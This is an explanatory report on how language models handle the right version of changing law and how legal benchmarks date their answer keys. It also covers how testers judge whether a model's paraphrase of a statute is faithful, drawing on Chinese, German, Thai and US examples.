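Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested the choice of version directly. China's Civil Code replaced a set of older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Succession Law, on January 1, 2021. Courts still apply the older statutes to many earlier events, such as a guarantee given in 2016 that led to a lawsuit in 2023. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the old statutes and half the Code. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, asked which provisions should apply, and used the provisions the court had cited as the answer key. The score is:

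score = provisions named in the right version ÷ provisions chosen by the court, the model or both

Suppose a court applied two articles of the Contract Law, and a model names one of them, cites the Civil Code in place of the other and adds an irrelevant provision. The model scores 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

Huang and colleagues tested nine models on random samples of 100 cases from each half, repeated four times. All nine scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when the old statutes did. The researchers later added newer models, including the last two in this table.

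| Model and reasoning effort | Old law applies | New law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 0.41 | 0.68 |

This study did record which law the wrong answers relied on. Across the nine original models, 69 to 94 percent of the wrong answers cited the Code where an older statute applied, and no more than 14 percent made the reverse error. These results are much stronger evidence of a preference for newer law than the Munich comparison of older and more recent facts, although the study covers only one legal system and one very large reform.

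The models seem to have made these errors despite knowing the old statutes. Shown the text of a provision, they could tell whether it came from the Code or an older statute at least 88 percent of the time. They also scored above 80 percent on 16 questions about when each applies, but they often failed to use the rule of applicability when a case did not mention it.

Reminding the models to consider the timing of events and retroactivity raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.14 to 0.47 and GPT-5.4's from 0.24 to 0.42, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 0.01 to 0.11. Huang and colleagues tried the reminder only on cases where the old law applied, so part of the gain may come from the models applying older law more often in general, which would lower their scores on other cases. The newer models show such a trade-off. With reasoning switched on at medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol improved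 from 0.12 to 0.41 on old-law cases but fell from 0.79 to 0.68 on new-law cases.

These errors also matter less, on average, than those in the Munich study. The Civil Code carried over much of the older statutes' content, so a model that cites the Code by mistake may still state the right rule. The Munich reviewers, by contrast, kept only questions where the version changes the result.

### Choosing the date to filter by

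A date filter works only if it is set to the right date. The Munich questions make this easy because their facts include a suitable date. Huang and colleagues point out that in real cases, choosing the date can be the main legal problem. If parties signed a contract in 2019 and one broke it in 2022, a filter set to the signing date returns the old Contract Law. But under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's transitional rules, the Civil Code governs disputes about performance after the Code took effect.

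Fan, Zhou and colleagues built a more flexible system, LegalSearch-R1, a small model trained to search the web for background and a date-filtered collection of 16 Chinese statutes for the wording of the law. In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, it found on the web that the Civil Code had changed the priority of notarized wills, then retrieved the older Succession Law. It correctly concluded that a recorded will could not override a notarized one, while the systems it was compared with applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

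LegalSearch-R1 had a ROUGE-L score of 96.7 on reciting dated provisions, while DeepSeek-V3.2, working from memory, scored 63.3. On multiple-choice case analysis, LegalSearch-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, at 46 percent compared with 50 percent. LegalSearch-R1's filter keeps only the law in force at the time of the case, so it would miss a more lenient criminal law passed later.

A single validity period for each version can't represent every transitional clause. A filter for June 1, 2025 would return the new § 578 for every German commercial lease, including those signed in 2020 that were still under the old rule. A developer could add the signing date as a second condition, but would have to do this for each such clause.

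Court rulings are even harder to handle because they can change what a provision means without changing its wording or dates. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes this as an unsolved problem for retrieval systems, since a ruling may bind only some courts or parties. It recommends that software either rely on an authoritative source for such changes or alert the user that the point needs legal interpretation.

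## What an undated answer key hides

Testers write a benchmark's answer key from the law as it stood on a particular day, so the key can go out of date just as a model can. If they don't record that day, the key can become wrong while the benchmark keeps producing scores.

### How an answer key expires

In 2024, a tester who asked whether a German tenant could object to a termination notice by email would have entered "no" in the answer key. That answer became wrong on January 1, 2025, when the amended § 574b took effect. The grading program only compares each new answer with the stored one, so it can't detect the change. From that day it marks "no" as correct and "yes" as wrong, which favours models with older training data.

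Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much of the answer key had gone out of date in NitiBench, the predecessor of NitiBench+. Its main part has 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, based on the 2024 text. Two years later, 2.3 percent of the citations in the key no longer matched the current law. One was to section 1435, on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act amended. At the same rate, about 11 percent would be out of date after ten years. Some of the amendments may have changed only the wording, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower than the share of outdated citations. An error of this size hardly matters when one model beats another by a wide margin, but it could matter when comparing the two best models on the researchers' new leaderboard, which are only 0.10 points out of 10 apart.

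Testers who draw questions from old judgments may also pair the court's ruling with today's legal text, either in the prompt or through a search tool that covers only current law. The ruling is still the right answer for its own case, but a model that reads today's text correctly can contradict it and lose marks. This happened with the Thai sister's claim to an old-age lump sum, which the court rejected under a section that now includes siblings.

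Some testers avoid the problem by leaving questions out. Prior and colleagues note that GerLayQA, a set of about 21,000 questions from a German legal forum, excludes those whose cited statutes had since changed. The tax part of NitiBench, a Thai benchmark, uses only rulings from after 2021 that matched the latest Revenue Code, which left 50 questions. Leaving questions out works only until the next amendment, and it removes the questions that would best show whether a model knows the law has changed.

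### How often the law changes after a judgment

For NitiBench+, Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts, the oldest from 1935. They compared each cited section's text on the day of the decision with its text on September 1, 2026. In 50.7 percent of the decisions, a later law had amended or repealed at least one cited section. The share was 67.1 percent for the Supreme Court, 62.4 percent for the Constitutional Court, 42.6 percent for the Administrative Courts and 23.3 percent for the Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases, whose decisions all date from 2016 or later.

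These figures overstate how many old rulings would come out differently today. They include every decision that cites at least one changed section, even if the amendment changed only the wording. In NitiBench+, 71 percent of the 1,670 questions rely on at least one changed section, although 65 percent of the individual citations are to unchanged text.

The researchers also examined what 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions record about time. They read each benchmark's data format, files or paper in October 2026.

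| What the benchmark records | Fully | In part |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes cited in the answer key | 20 | 24 |
| Date of each case, exam or question | 10 | 15 |
| Version of the statute | 9 | 1 |
| Date of the snapshot of the law | 10 | 5 |

Practice seems to be improving. Five of the 14 benchmarks from 2026 fully identify the version, compared with four of the 39 older ones.

The researchers conclude that none of the 53 grades a model on whether it uses the right version of the law. This is too strong, because the 53 include two specialized tests of how models handle changes in the law over time. In the German benchmark by Prior and colleagues, an LLM judge gave a separate score for the choice of version. In the study of China's Civil Code by Huang and colleagues, the score counts only provisions from the right version. The criticism is fair for general benchmarks such as LegalBench and LawBench,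 which do not record a version at all.

### The same section in two wordings

To measure how much the wrong version of the law lowers scores, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had relied on, in either the wording in force on the day of the decision or the wording of September 2026. Each model answered all 1,670 questions three times with each version. In a second test, the models had a search tool that covered either the law in force on the day of the decision or only current law. The table shows how many points out of 10 the models lost, on average, with current law.

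| Cited law since the decision | Questions | Loss with sections supplied | Loss with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

For the unchanged sections, which serve as a control, the two prompts were identical and the scores almost equal, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses on the other questions. A repealed section has no current wording to supply, so the loss of 0.79 points comes from missing law rather than from a changed rule. The losses with search were smaller partly because the tool often failed to find the court's sections in either collection. It found 48 percent of them in the dated collection and 40 percent in the current one.

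The whole loss on amended law came from changes to the rule. On the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the models lost 0.45 points, as the first section reported. On the other 331, where only the wording had changed, they lost nothing. Two examples show the difference:

- The 1976 text of section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code divides marital property equally between "the man and the woman". The 2025 text gives an equal share to each spouse. A divorcing couple's two plots of land are divided in half under either text.
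- The 1941 text of section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act protects good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections", which are 114 and 115. The 1999 text mentions only section 115. In a case decided in 1996, a court had cancelled a sale under section 114, and the later text would no longer protect the buyer.

The researchers measured the size of each amendment by comparing the three-character sequences in the two texts:

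d = 1 − (sequences found in both texts ÷ sequences found in either text)

The result, *d*, is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequence in common. Changes of wording barely lowered scores, whatever their size. Changes of rule lowered scores by 0.21 points when *d* was below its median of 0.24 and by 0.54 points when it was above. Small amendments can therefore matter, so a tester can't use the size of an edit to decide which answers to review. The paper attributes the sorting into rule and wording changes to the researchers in one place and to the LLM judge in another, so it is unclear how much of it a person checked.

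An important edit to British legislation can be very small. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes two successive versions of one law, from November 2012 and May 2022, whose enacted text differs only in paragraph 38(2), although each file is about 105 kilobytes. In 12 of the 259 pairs of versions in the same collection, only the editors' "Valid from" notes differed. A program can find all these differences, but someone still has to decide whether they affect the answer.

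An average loss of 0.25 points is modest compared with the 0.8 to 2.4 points that the 13 models gained when given the text in force rather than no legal text. But the stronger models generally lost more from the wrong version. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13 with the sections supplied, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT 8B lost 0.09 and 0.48. Akarajaradwong and colleagues expect the penalty to grow as models improve. However, they did not run this experiment on proprietary models, and a model that can recall the old rule might detect that the supplied text does not fit the date.

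### Why section numbers are not enough

In the bankruptcy case, as with the sister's claim, a benchmark that scores only section numbers would give full credit to a model that applied the later text. The models' citation scores fell slightly on questions where the rule had changed, but a lower score doesn't show whether a model used an outdated version or missed the section.

Grading only the verdict also misses most of the loss from reading the wrong version of the law, because most of that loss is in the reasoning. On questions with amended law, 57.6 percent of answers agreed with the court when the models read the current text, and 59.2 percent did when they read the text in force at the time. Among answers with the right verdict, the average mark was 4.83 with the current text and 5.12 with the text in force at the time.

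Repeals are easier to detect than amendments. Across the 13 models and all the questions, citation F1 averaged about 0.11 lower with the current text. Amended law can account for only about 0.01 of that difference, so nearly all the rest must come from repealed sections, which the models rarely cited when the prompt did not contain them.

### Current models on the text in force

The NitiBench+ leaderboard uses the law in force on the day of each decision. The table shows scores out of 10 for the top seven of its 33 models as of November 13, 2026, and for four others.

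| Model | From memory | With search | Sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 7.55 | 7.89 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 6.63 | 7.53 | 7.58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
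| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 |

With search, the five best models score within 0.25 points of each other. Each answered every question only once, so their order could be partly chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, scores much lower on Thai law from memory, but with search it scores as well as when it is given the court's sections. It costs about 2 cents per question, compared with 13 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.74 for Claude Fable 5.2.

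When given the sections, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers, and the open-weight models did so in 39 to 79 percent. Most of the remaining errors are in applying the law, since the models already had the text.

The questions are unpublished, but the judgments behind them are public, so a model may have been trained on some of those judgments. That could raise its score, especially when it answers from memory. The leaderboard also can't show how much the best models' scores would fall if they were given the current text, because it doesn't test them that way.

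### A dated key needs reliable consolidated text

To record the right version, a tester needs an accurate text for each date. Legislatures usually publish amendments as editing instructions, which somebody has to apply to the old text. Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, gives an example from October 2022, when a law amended the article of the Commercial Code on who can be elected to a commercial court:

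1. Paragraph I of the law made several small edits, such as replacing the second "and" in one item with "or". It also replaced the article's last paragraph with a new part II, which mentioned a "trade directory". These changes took effect on October 26, 2022.
2. Paragraph II replaced "trade directory" in the new part II with the name of a national register.
3. Paragraph III delayed that last change until January 1, 2023.

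One law therefore produced two new versions of the article, about ten weeks apart. The instructions also have to be applied in order, because the article had no part II until paragraph I created it. Staff at the French government's legal publisher made such edits by hand, and the consolidated text they produced has no legal value. Silber's program, which turns the instructions into computer code, automated 93 percent of the operations. Some of the rest were ambiguous even to a human reader.

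Government websites can also be slow to include amendments. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to a German data protection law that took effect on May 14, 2024 were still missing from the government's online text on July 30, 2025. Courts can use the wrong version too. In October 2019, a German court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier. A benchmark that took its answer from that judgment would repeat the court's mistake.

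The same researchers tested whether a language model could merge amendments into German statutes. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the old text of a section and the amendment from the official gazette. They compared its output with the text on the government's website, ignoring differences in spacing. The test covered 908 single amendments and 117 chains averaging 2.79 amendments each, which the model applied one after another.

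| Statute | Single amendments merged exactly | Chains merged exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 76% | 29% |
| Civil Code | 59% | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 53% | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 30% | 2% |
| All four | 50% | 21% |

Mistakes accumulate along a chain, because a later amendment may refer to words that an earlier one should have inserted. If each step had an independent 50 percent chance of success, about 15 percent of chains of average length would be exact, so the observed 21 percent is not surprising. The Civil Code result comes from only nine chains.

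Most of these failures are hard to see in the similarity scores. Average ROUGE-L was 0.95 for single amendments and 0.93 for chains. For single amendments, the Income Tax Act had the fewest exact matches but the highest ROUGE-L, 0.98. A legal expert rated 100 of the inexact results and found that 36 materially changed the section. Another 12 made a major change, a category that includes confusing "may" with "must". If those 100 are typical of the single amendments, roughly a quarter of all the merged sections misstated the law in a way that matters. Most of the errors would be easy to correct once someone found them.

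Not every mismatch was the model's error. Extracting the amendments from multi-column PDF files introduced mistakes, especially for the Income Tax Act. The researchers also had no official archive of past versions to check against, and they left out five gazettes with retroactive amendments because the government's website does not backdate its text. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what AI can now do.

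Other methods have had very different results. A French system in Etcheverry's *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025) succeeded more than 63 percent of the time on a difficult bill. Prior, Hof and colleagues cite a Japanese program from 2008 that used only 16 text patterns and was 99.47 percent accurate. The program worked from structured files rather than PDFs, which suggests that how a government publishes its amendments can matter as much as the technology.

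Using AI to build the whole key adds further risks. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes an attempt to do this for Indian rules on rooftop solar power, which have no official consolidation. People who checked 60 candidate cases reached a different outcome from the AI-built key in 18. An AI system had also extracted the list of amendments. Gaps in such a list are hard to notice, because a rule whose replacement is missing still appears to be in force.

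### What a benchmark should record

A dated answer key should give the source of the text, the date of the snapshot, the period when each version was valid and the date of the facts. The public part of NitiBench+ has most of this information for the sister's claim.

| What to record | Entry for the sister's claim |
|---|---|
| Source | Social Security Act, section 77 *quater* |
| Snapshot of current law | September 1, 2026 |
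| Validity of the version used | October 9, 2002 to October 19, 2015 |
| Date of the judgment | 2014 |
| Date of the facts | No separate entry |

Exact dates make a key easier to check. A diagram in the NitiBench+ paper labels the old and current wordings of this section 1999 and 2015, but the record gives their start dates as 2002 and 2023. Validity dates also let a program list every question whose law has changed since the last snapshot. Testers can then keep those questions as tests of past law instead of deleting them. Fan, Zhou and colleagues built such a record for Chinese legislation with help from law students. It gives start and end dates for provisions across 13 amendments.

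NitiBench+ is weaker for omitting the date of the facts in each case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose the version of each law in force on the day of the judgment, although they note in their appendix that courts apply the law in force when the facts occurred. If an amendment took effect between the two dates, the answer key may contain the wrong version. They describe citations to laws already repealed by the day of the judgment as rare, but they don't report how often an amendment came between the facts and the judgment. New procedural rules usually apply to older disputes too, so a benchmark should record both dates and which one determines the version.

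Outsiders also need the dated texts to check an answer key. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that a fair benchmark should release its full collection of past and current law, but they have published only the sections cited in 498 public cases. Other researchers can use these to repeat the test that supplies the text, but not the search tests.

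## Does a paraphrase say what the law says?

A model that has found the right version of a provision will usually paraphrase it. Readers often want this, because official texts are long and hard to follow. But a tester can't check a paraphrase word by word, and has to decide which changes of wording matter.

### A working definition

A paraphrase is faithful if it gives the same legal result as the official text for every set of facts within its stated scope. For a set of facts *f*, this means:

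result under the paraphrase (*f*) = result under the official text (*f*), for every *f* in scope

An answer's scope is the one stated in it or, if none is stated, the scope of the question. "Leaving aside the exceptions, an employer must give 60 days' notice" is faithful to the WARN Act, but removing the first four words would broaden its scope and make it unfaithful. By the same definition, an amendment that changes a law's wording but not its rule is a faithful paraphrase of the old text.

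A paraphrase is unfaithful if it gives a different result from the law on any set of facts. The possible facts are endless, so matching results can't prove a paraphrase faithful. A tester therefore does best to look near the edges of the rule, such as the last day of a time limit or the fiftieth employee when a rule applies to employers with 50 or more.

### Six worked pairs

The table applies the definition to six common changes. The time limit for appeals is invented, and the other rules come from the WARN Act.

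| Change | Official rule | Paraphrase | Facts that give different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" for "shall" | An employer relying on an exception "shall give as much notice as is practicable" | The employer "may" give such notice | An owner could give two days' notice but gives none. Only the official rule makes this a breach. |
| "Or" for "and" | A layoff counts as a mass layoff if it affects at least 33 percent of employees and at least 50 employees | At least 33 percent or at least 50 | A site with 300 workers lays off 60. Only the paraphrase makes this a mass layoff. |
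| Posting for receipt | "A tenant may appeal within 14 days after receipt of the decision" | "… after posting of the decision" | A decision posted on March 2 arrives on March 5, and the tenant appeals on March 18. The appeal is in time under the official rule and late under the paraphrase. |
| Dropped exception | 60 days' notice of a closing, except after a natural disaster and in some other cases | 60 days' notice of every closing | A flood wrecks a factory, and the owner gives notice and closes it the next day. Only the paraphrase makes this a breach. |
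| Ordinary word for a defined term | The count of 50 leaves out "part-time employees", which the Act defines to include anyone employed for fewer than 6 of the past 12 months | The count leaves out people who work part of the week | A site with 100 full-time workers lays off 55, ten of them hired three months ago. The count is 45 under the official rule and 55 under the paraphrase. |
| Omitted duty | Notice goes to the workers or their representatives, the state and the chief local elected official | The employer must notify the workers | An owner notifies only the workers. This is a breach of the official rule. |

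The last paraphrase is true but incomplete. It faithfully answers "What does the owner owe the workers?" but not "Whom must the owner notify?" Dropping an exception is more serious, because the paraphrase then covers the excepted cases and gives the wrong result for them.

Defined terms cause a further difficulty because people can read the same paraphrase in different ways. Many English speakers would accept "in writing" as a paraphrase of the "text form" that German tenants now need for their objections, since an email is writing. A German lawyer might take it to mean "written form", which Prior and colleagues treat as a separate legal term and which an email does not satisfy. The lawyer would then wrongly conclude that tenants cannot object by email, so a test has to specify whose reading counts.

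### When the official text is itself disputed

The definition assumes that the official text gives one result for each set of facts, but people go to court partly because they disagree about what a text means. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a US appeals court considered whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping", which his insurance covered. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked AI models for the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that models train on so much everyday English that they can predict how ordinary people use words.

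If models could do this reliably, a tester could use them to settle what the official text means before checking the paraphrase. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), at Georgetown University and the University of South Carolina, tested the idea in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about insurance claims, each of which depended on the meaning of a term in the policy. They asked each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some added a "not", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

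Models reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer for all 138 scenarios, so their answers can hardly have depended on the facts.

Agreement on all nine wordings is a demanding standard, particularly as some questions, such as whether the model disagrees that a person is not covered, are hard for people too. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion on all nine wordings in just five scenarios, but on at least eight of them in 68. Even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the models were consistent across the other five only a third of the time.

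The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 native English speakers who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study. GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments. With the best possible cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", its probabilities matched the majority of people in 83 percent of scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers "Escape of Water" from an internal source. GPT-4 gave a high probability that the damage was covered, but only 17 percent of people judged that it was.

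Purushothama and colleagues used mostly small or old models because they wanted to test the claim that training on a huge amount of text is enough. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how stable current models are. They describe a follow-up by Petersen and others, which found that GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly steady answers across wordings but still matched people's judgments poorly.

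The definition needs adjusting for disputed meanings. Where courts could reasonably reach either of two results, a faithful paraphrase should leave both open. Replacing "landscaping" with "looking after plants and lawns" would decide the trampoline case against the contractor, while "landscaping work" would leave it undecided. Testers then need experts to say which results are reasonable, and the experts may disagree. But most of the worked pairs don't raise this problem. For example, testers can see that March 16 and March 19 are different deadlines without a theory of ordinary meaning.

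### Word overlap and entailment

Word overlap is the easiest way to judge a paraphrase but the least useful, because the most dangerous changes in the table involve a single word. Replacing "and" with "or" in the mass-layoff test still gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.95, and replacing "receipt" with "posting" in the appeal rule gives 0.92. The earlier swap of "may" for "shall" scored about the same.

Entailment models come closer to testing meaning because they judge whether one text follows from another. A tester can use them to check whether the paraphrase follows from the official text. That check alone would pass the first pair, because an employer who must give notice is also allowed to give it, so "may" follows from "shall". It would also pass the summary that mentions only the workers, which follows from the full rule.

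Running the check in both directions catches both paraphrases, since the official rule does not follow from either. But the two-way check also rejects every deliberately narrow summary. Neither the one-way nor the two-way check works if the checker is given too little of the law. For example, a flat duty to give 60 days' notice looks correct when compared with § 2102(a) alone, because the disaster exception is in § 2102(b) and the definition of a part-time employee is in § 2101.

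Ready-made entailment models also make different kinds of mistakes. On short, separate claims, *DecMetrics* (2025) reports 83 percent precision and 99 percent recall for one model, and 97 percent precision and 90 percent recall for another. A tester who switched models would therefore change which errors go undetected. Both models scored fairly well, but the claims were not specifically legal.

### Checklists of separate claims

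Lawyers tend to check an answer piece by piece. Four lawyers told Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) how they review a colleague's work, and the researchers built *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* to imitate that process. One lawyer said that if there are five exceptions, they check that all five are there.

LeMAJ splits an answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information. An LLM judge with access to the source document marks each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that is missing. The scores are:

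correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)

Scoring correctness and recall separately helps distinguish the errors in the worked pairs. An answer that replaces "shall" with "may" scores lower on correctness, while one that omits notice to the state scores lower only on recall.

Splitting an answer into data points can also change its meaning. In one of the LeMAJ paper's examples, the original answer is that payment "is due within 45 days" after the customer receives an invoice. The tool paraphrases this as a data point in which payment "must be received" within 45 days, then marks its own paraphrase correct. If a customer sends the money on day 44 and it arrives on day 47, the payment is late under the data point's wording, but it is debatable whether it is late under the original answer's "due".

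Connecting words are especially easy to lose. If a tool splits the mass-layoff test into one claim about 33 percent and another about 50 employees, a paraphrase that wrongly joins them with "or" still contains both claims, so the checklist doesn't show the error.

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method developed at Thomson Reuters that checks an answer against one written by a legal expert. The expert's answer separates required information from helpful extras. To measure recall, a model turns the required information into a list of criteria and counts how many the tested answer meets. To measure precision, it splits the tested answer into elements and counts how many the expert's answer supports. In the paper's example, on expert affidavits in Minnesota medical malpractice cases, the tested answer meets three of four criteria, for a recall of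 0.75, and the expert's answer supports four of its six elements, for a precision of 0.67.

The researchers combine the two in an F2 score, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

They prefer recall because a legal question often has several valid authorities, and an answer unfairly loses precision when it cites one the expert left out.

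Four American legal experts scored five models' answers to 20 questions, 100 answers in all. The table shows how closely each automatic method's scores followed the experts' scores. DeCE and the single-score judge both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge the answers.

| Method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 |
| LLM judge giving one score from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker, which tests separate claims for entailment in both directions | 0.38 |
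| G-Eval, an LLM judge scoring precision and recall | 0.42 |
| GPTScore, an LLM judge scoring precision and recall | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

DeCE's lead is large, but the comparison favours it because the experts also judged precision and recall, and the researchers combined their judgments into the same F2 score. Only one expert scored each answer, so we can't tell how well two experts would have agreed. Thomson Reuters was still using DeCE in August 2026, according to *Thomson* (2026).

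The criteria are also paraphrases, and models write them. Experts reviewed all 979 and changed 12 percent, sometimes to tighten loose wording or to separate a statute's requirements from those of case law. Reviewing the criteria takes much less time than grading every answer, and skipping the review would leave mistakes in them.

A plain checklist gives every item equal weight. If the key has ten criteria and an answer misses only the disaster exception, recall is 0.90, although the answer would not help the owner of the flooded factory. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) proposes weighting each point by importance. If the exception counted as much as the other nine criteria together, the score would fall to 0.50. Somebody would have to choose the weights for each question, because the exception is irrelevant to an owner closing a factory to save money.

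A test can also separate omissions from contradictions. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a test of answers about science, the judge records whether an answer states, contradicts or does not address each required claim. This works well for "may" and for the missing notice to the state. A dropped exception is harder to classify, because the answer never mentions natural disasters but contradicts the rule about them by requiring notice of every closing.

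### How closely judges agree with experts

An LLM judge with a written rubric could in principle catch all six changes, because it can read definitions and exceptions in other sections and consider facts that would expose a difference. Experts would need to mark the same answers to show whether it does so in practice.

In the Munich study, a legal expert scored 192 answers, four for each of 48 questions, without seeing the judge's marks. Prior and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overall kappa was 0.751, and the expert's and judge's scores differed by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was highest on whether the outcome was right (0.860) and lowest on whether the answer identified the right provisions (0.549). The researchers explain that outcomes are close to yes or no, while judging a set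 of citations involves more discretion.

Judging a paraphrase is probably closer to the harder task, because it also requires deciding how much credit to give a partial match. Agreement was also higher for answers written with retrieved law (0.733 to 0.805) than for answers from memory or web search (0.593 to 0.639), where unfaithful statements of the law were more common. Because there was only one expert, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's habits or mistakes.

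Judges can also give the same work different marks. In GPBAM, the German exam study, three open-weight models marked every legal opinion. Claude Opus 5 averaged 70.1 out of 100 from gpt-oss-120b, 74.3 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 90.5 from Qwen3.6-35B. But the three judges ranked the 32 tested models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. They differed mainly in how strictly they marked, so their marks are much better for comparing models than for measuring how good any one model is.

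Zubaer and colleagues have no human marks for these opinions. As a partial check, they had Claude Opus 5 mark 21 of them. Its ranking was close to the panel's, with a correlation of 0.85, but it was stricter with the opinions that the panel had marked highly. Its written comments show that the panel had been more lenient about invented provisions and results stated the wrong way round. Both are serious errors, and the second is the kind that an unfaithful paraphrase makes.

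Human markers also disagree with one another. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many examiners marked the same German law exam answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, over a third of the scale. This is not directly comparable with the 20-point gap between the LLM judges, because the gap between the highest and lowest marks grows with the number of markers, and the judges' figures are averages over 81 opinions. In BenGER, another German benchmark, agreement between the LLM judge and a pool of human markers had a kappa of 0.60.

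Marking an answer in smaller pieces can help lawyers agree on whether it is accurate, but not on whether it includes everything it should. Two legal experts each marked 150 answers about contracts. When they gave each answer an overall mark for correctness, they agreed on 77 percent. When they marked LeMAJ's data points instead, agreement rose to 88 percent. Agreement on relevance, which included whether anything important was missing, barely changed, from 53 to 54 percent.

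### RAND's six categories

A yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 1 doesn't show in what way a statement is wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organization, instead sorted claims about RAND's own reports into six categories of truthfulness and asked AI systems to judge them. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the study from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, lists the categories as explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, subject to divergent positions, contradicted and unsupported.

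The study covers policy reports, not statutes, but several of its categories would suit legal paraphrases. The official text contradicts a paraphrase that says "may" where the law says "shall". People hold divergent positions on what "landscaping" means, which a verdict of right or wrong can't record. "Partly true" is less helpful, because it could describe both the harmless summary for workers and the dropped exception that misleads a factory owner. A tester would still need to ask whether the difference between the paraphrase and the law changes a legal result.

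The systems put 48 to 54 percent of the claims in the right category. According to the ChatGPT-written summary, this rose to between 75 and 80 percent when the researchers reduced the categories to true and false. If the categories were equally common, guessing would be right about a sixth of the time with six categories and half the time with two, so both results are better than guessing. They suggest that the systems were much better at telling roughly whether a claim was true than at identifying what was wrong with it.

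### Should testers rely on LLM judges?

The main argument for LLM judges is that they save experts' time. Yu and colleagues estimate that a legal expert needs about 45 minutes to evaluate one answer thoroughly. At that rate, marking GPBAM's 2,592 opinions once would take more than 1,900 hours, and full legal opinions probably take longer to mark than the answers Yu and colleagues considered. Without automatic marking, most of the comparisons between dozens of models would not exist. Measuring word overlap saves just as much time, but its scores have almost no relation to experts' judgments.

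Supporters can also point out that experts disagree with each other, so a judge that differs from one expert is not necessarily wrong. This is a fair defence of moderate agreement, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. Two lawyers may give an incomplete answer different marks while both noticing that it has changed a duty into a power. Missing that change would be a different and worse kind of mistake.

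Critics argue that an AI judge can misread the law in the same way as the model it is marking. In a small example from Prior and colleagues' work, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was supposed to write questions only about substantive amendments, but human reviewers rejected some of them because the amendment was only editorial. Judging a paraphrase mainly requires deciding whether two wordings have the same legal effect, and a strong model sometimes got this wrong even when given both texts.

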